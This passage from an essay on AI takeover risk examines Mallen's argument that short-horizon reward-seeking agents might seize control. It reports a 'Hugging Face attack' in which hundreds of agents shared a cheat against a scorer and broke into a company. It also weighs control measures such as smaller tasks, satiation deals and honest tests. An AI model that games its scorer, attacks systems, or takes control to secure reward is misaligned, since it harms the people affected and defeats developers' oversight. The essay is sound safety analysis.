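This is a good objection to any argument that concludes directly from the coffee robot that humans will lose control. It is weaker against Mallen's argument, which doesn't rely on shutdown avoidance. The AI he describes takes control because that is the most reliable way to get its score.

Thorstad's other requirement, that an AI must be extremely misaligned before we should expect it to disempower humanity, also applies to Mallen's argument. The AI might give far too little weight to the harm, or it might have some other goal that it could advance far enough to outweigh the harm.

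A short horizon makes the second kind of misalignment unlikely. If an agent can already expect a score of 0.95 out of 1, a takeover can add at most 0.05. An agent that counted disempowering humanity as a loss of 0.1 would not take over for that gain. A schemer that wants as many paperclips as possible for all time has so much to gain that a modest concern for people might not stop it. Short-horizon agents therefore don't need very good values to leave people in control, but they do need some. A pure on-episode reward seeker cares only about its score, so it has the first kind of misalignment.

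Whether training would produce such a pure agent is an open question. Thorstad doubts that failures of training will be so extreme, partly because language models understand moral reasons well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are some evidence against relying on that understanding, since few of them held back on ethical grounds. But breaking into a company is much less serious than permanently disempowering humanity, so their behaviour doesn't show that they would do the latter.

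Thorstad also concludes that showing that AIs will seek power in a dangerous way requires more specific assumptions about how people build and train them. Cotra's argument makes such assumptions, but Thorstad's paper doesn't discuss it. For short-horizon agents, the weak point in Cotra's argument is the step from reward on the current episode to control over future rewards.

### Giving agents smaller tasks

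One remedy is to give each agent a smaller task. Mallen contrasts an agent whose task is to advance the frontier of AI capabilities with a group of agents that each do a small part of that job, such as making one stage of training more efficient on a limited budget. A takeover could plausibly help an agent advance the frontier, but it would be a very roundabout way to do one of the smaller tasks.

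People would then be responsible for the long-term plan and for combining the results. This is slower, and Mallen compares the inefficiency to that of a bureaucracy. Companies might accept this slower approach only after seeing enough serious misbehaviour from agents with ambitious tasks. MONA goes further by training an agent one step at a time, and it has a similar disadvantage.

An agent with a small task can also have large ambitions. Each agent in the Hugging Face attack had a single exercise to solve, yet hundreds of them joined the attack because they faced the same scorer and could use the same cheat. Dividing up the work is likely to help more if the agents can't communicate freely and have little use for one another's discoveries. It also helps only if each agent regards its own part as the whole episode. If developers reward every agent for the success of the overall project, each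 agent has the large task again.

### Giving agents what they want

If an AI wants only a high score, developers could promise it most of what it wants as long as it appears to cooperate, which Mallen calls *satiation*. An AI that expects a score of 0.98 for cooperating can gain at most 0.02 by taking over, so it would need to be more than 98% sure of success to try it. It would also be harder for anyone else to bribe.

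The AI has to trust the promise, so developers have a practical reason not to lie to it. Mallen suggests always telling the truth about rewards, at least in a designated part of the AI's instructions. He expects that AIs will soon learn from experience while in use, so they would discover the lies of a developer who earned their trust in training and then exploited it.

Developers could remove the need for trust by fixing the AI's score in advance so that nobody could change it, but the AI would then have nothing to lose by misbehaving. If they make the score depend on cooperation, they keep their influence over the AI but give it a reason to control whoever decides whether it has cooperated.

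An AI with a guaranteed score may also stop trying. Mallen hopes that if it has other, better motives, it could instead concentrate on helping once it no longer needs to chase a score. But any long-term ambition it has may also gain influence once its simpler wants are satisfied. He considers satiation speculative and doesn't think it would keep ever more capable AIs safe indefinitely. It also works less well if the company continues to train the AI on its everyday work, which may teach it to respond to other rewards.

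Mallen and Woodruff have proposed preparing for satiation during training. Developers would give the AI a mild form of reward seeking that they can easily satisfy, in the hope that flawed rewards will strengthen this motive instead of a more dangerous one. The AI would believe what developers told it about rewards and ignore offers from anyone else. But it might also cheat more often, or seek reward more consistently, than it otherwise would.

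Similar deals could make honest tests more useful, since an AI that doesn't care whether developers keep using it has no reason to refuse a reward for revealing its aims. But if developers withdraw every AI that reveals itself, those they keep using will include any that didn't believe the offer. Mallen would devote about 10% of direct work on fitness-seeking to satiation, honest tests and other cooperation with these AIs, and about 30% to alignment, mainly to prevent developers from creating fitness-seekers.
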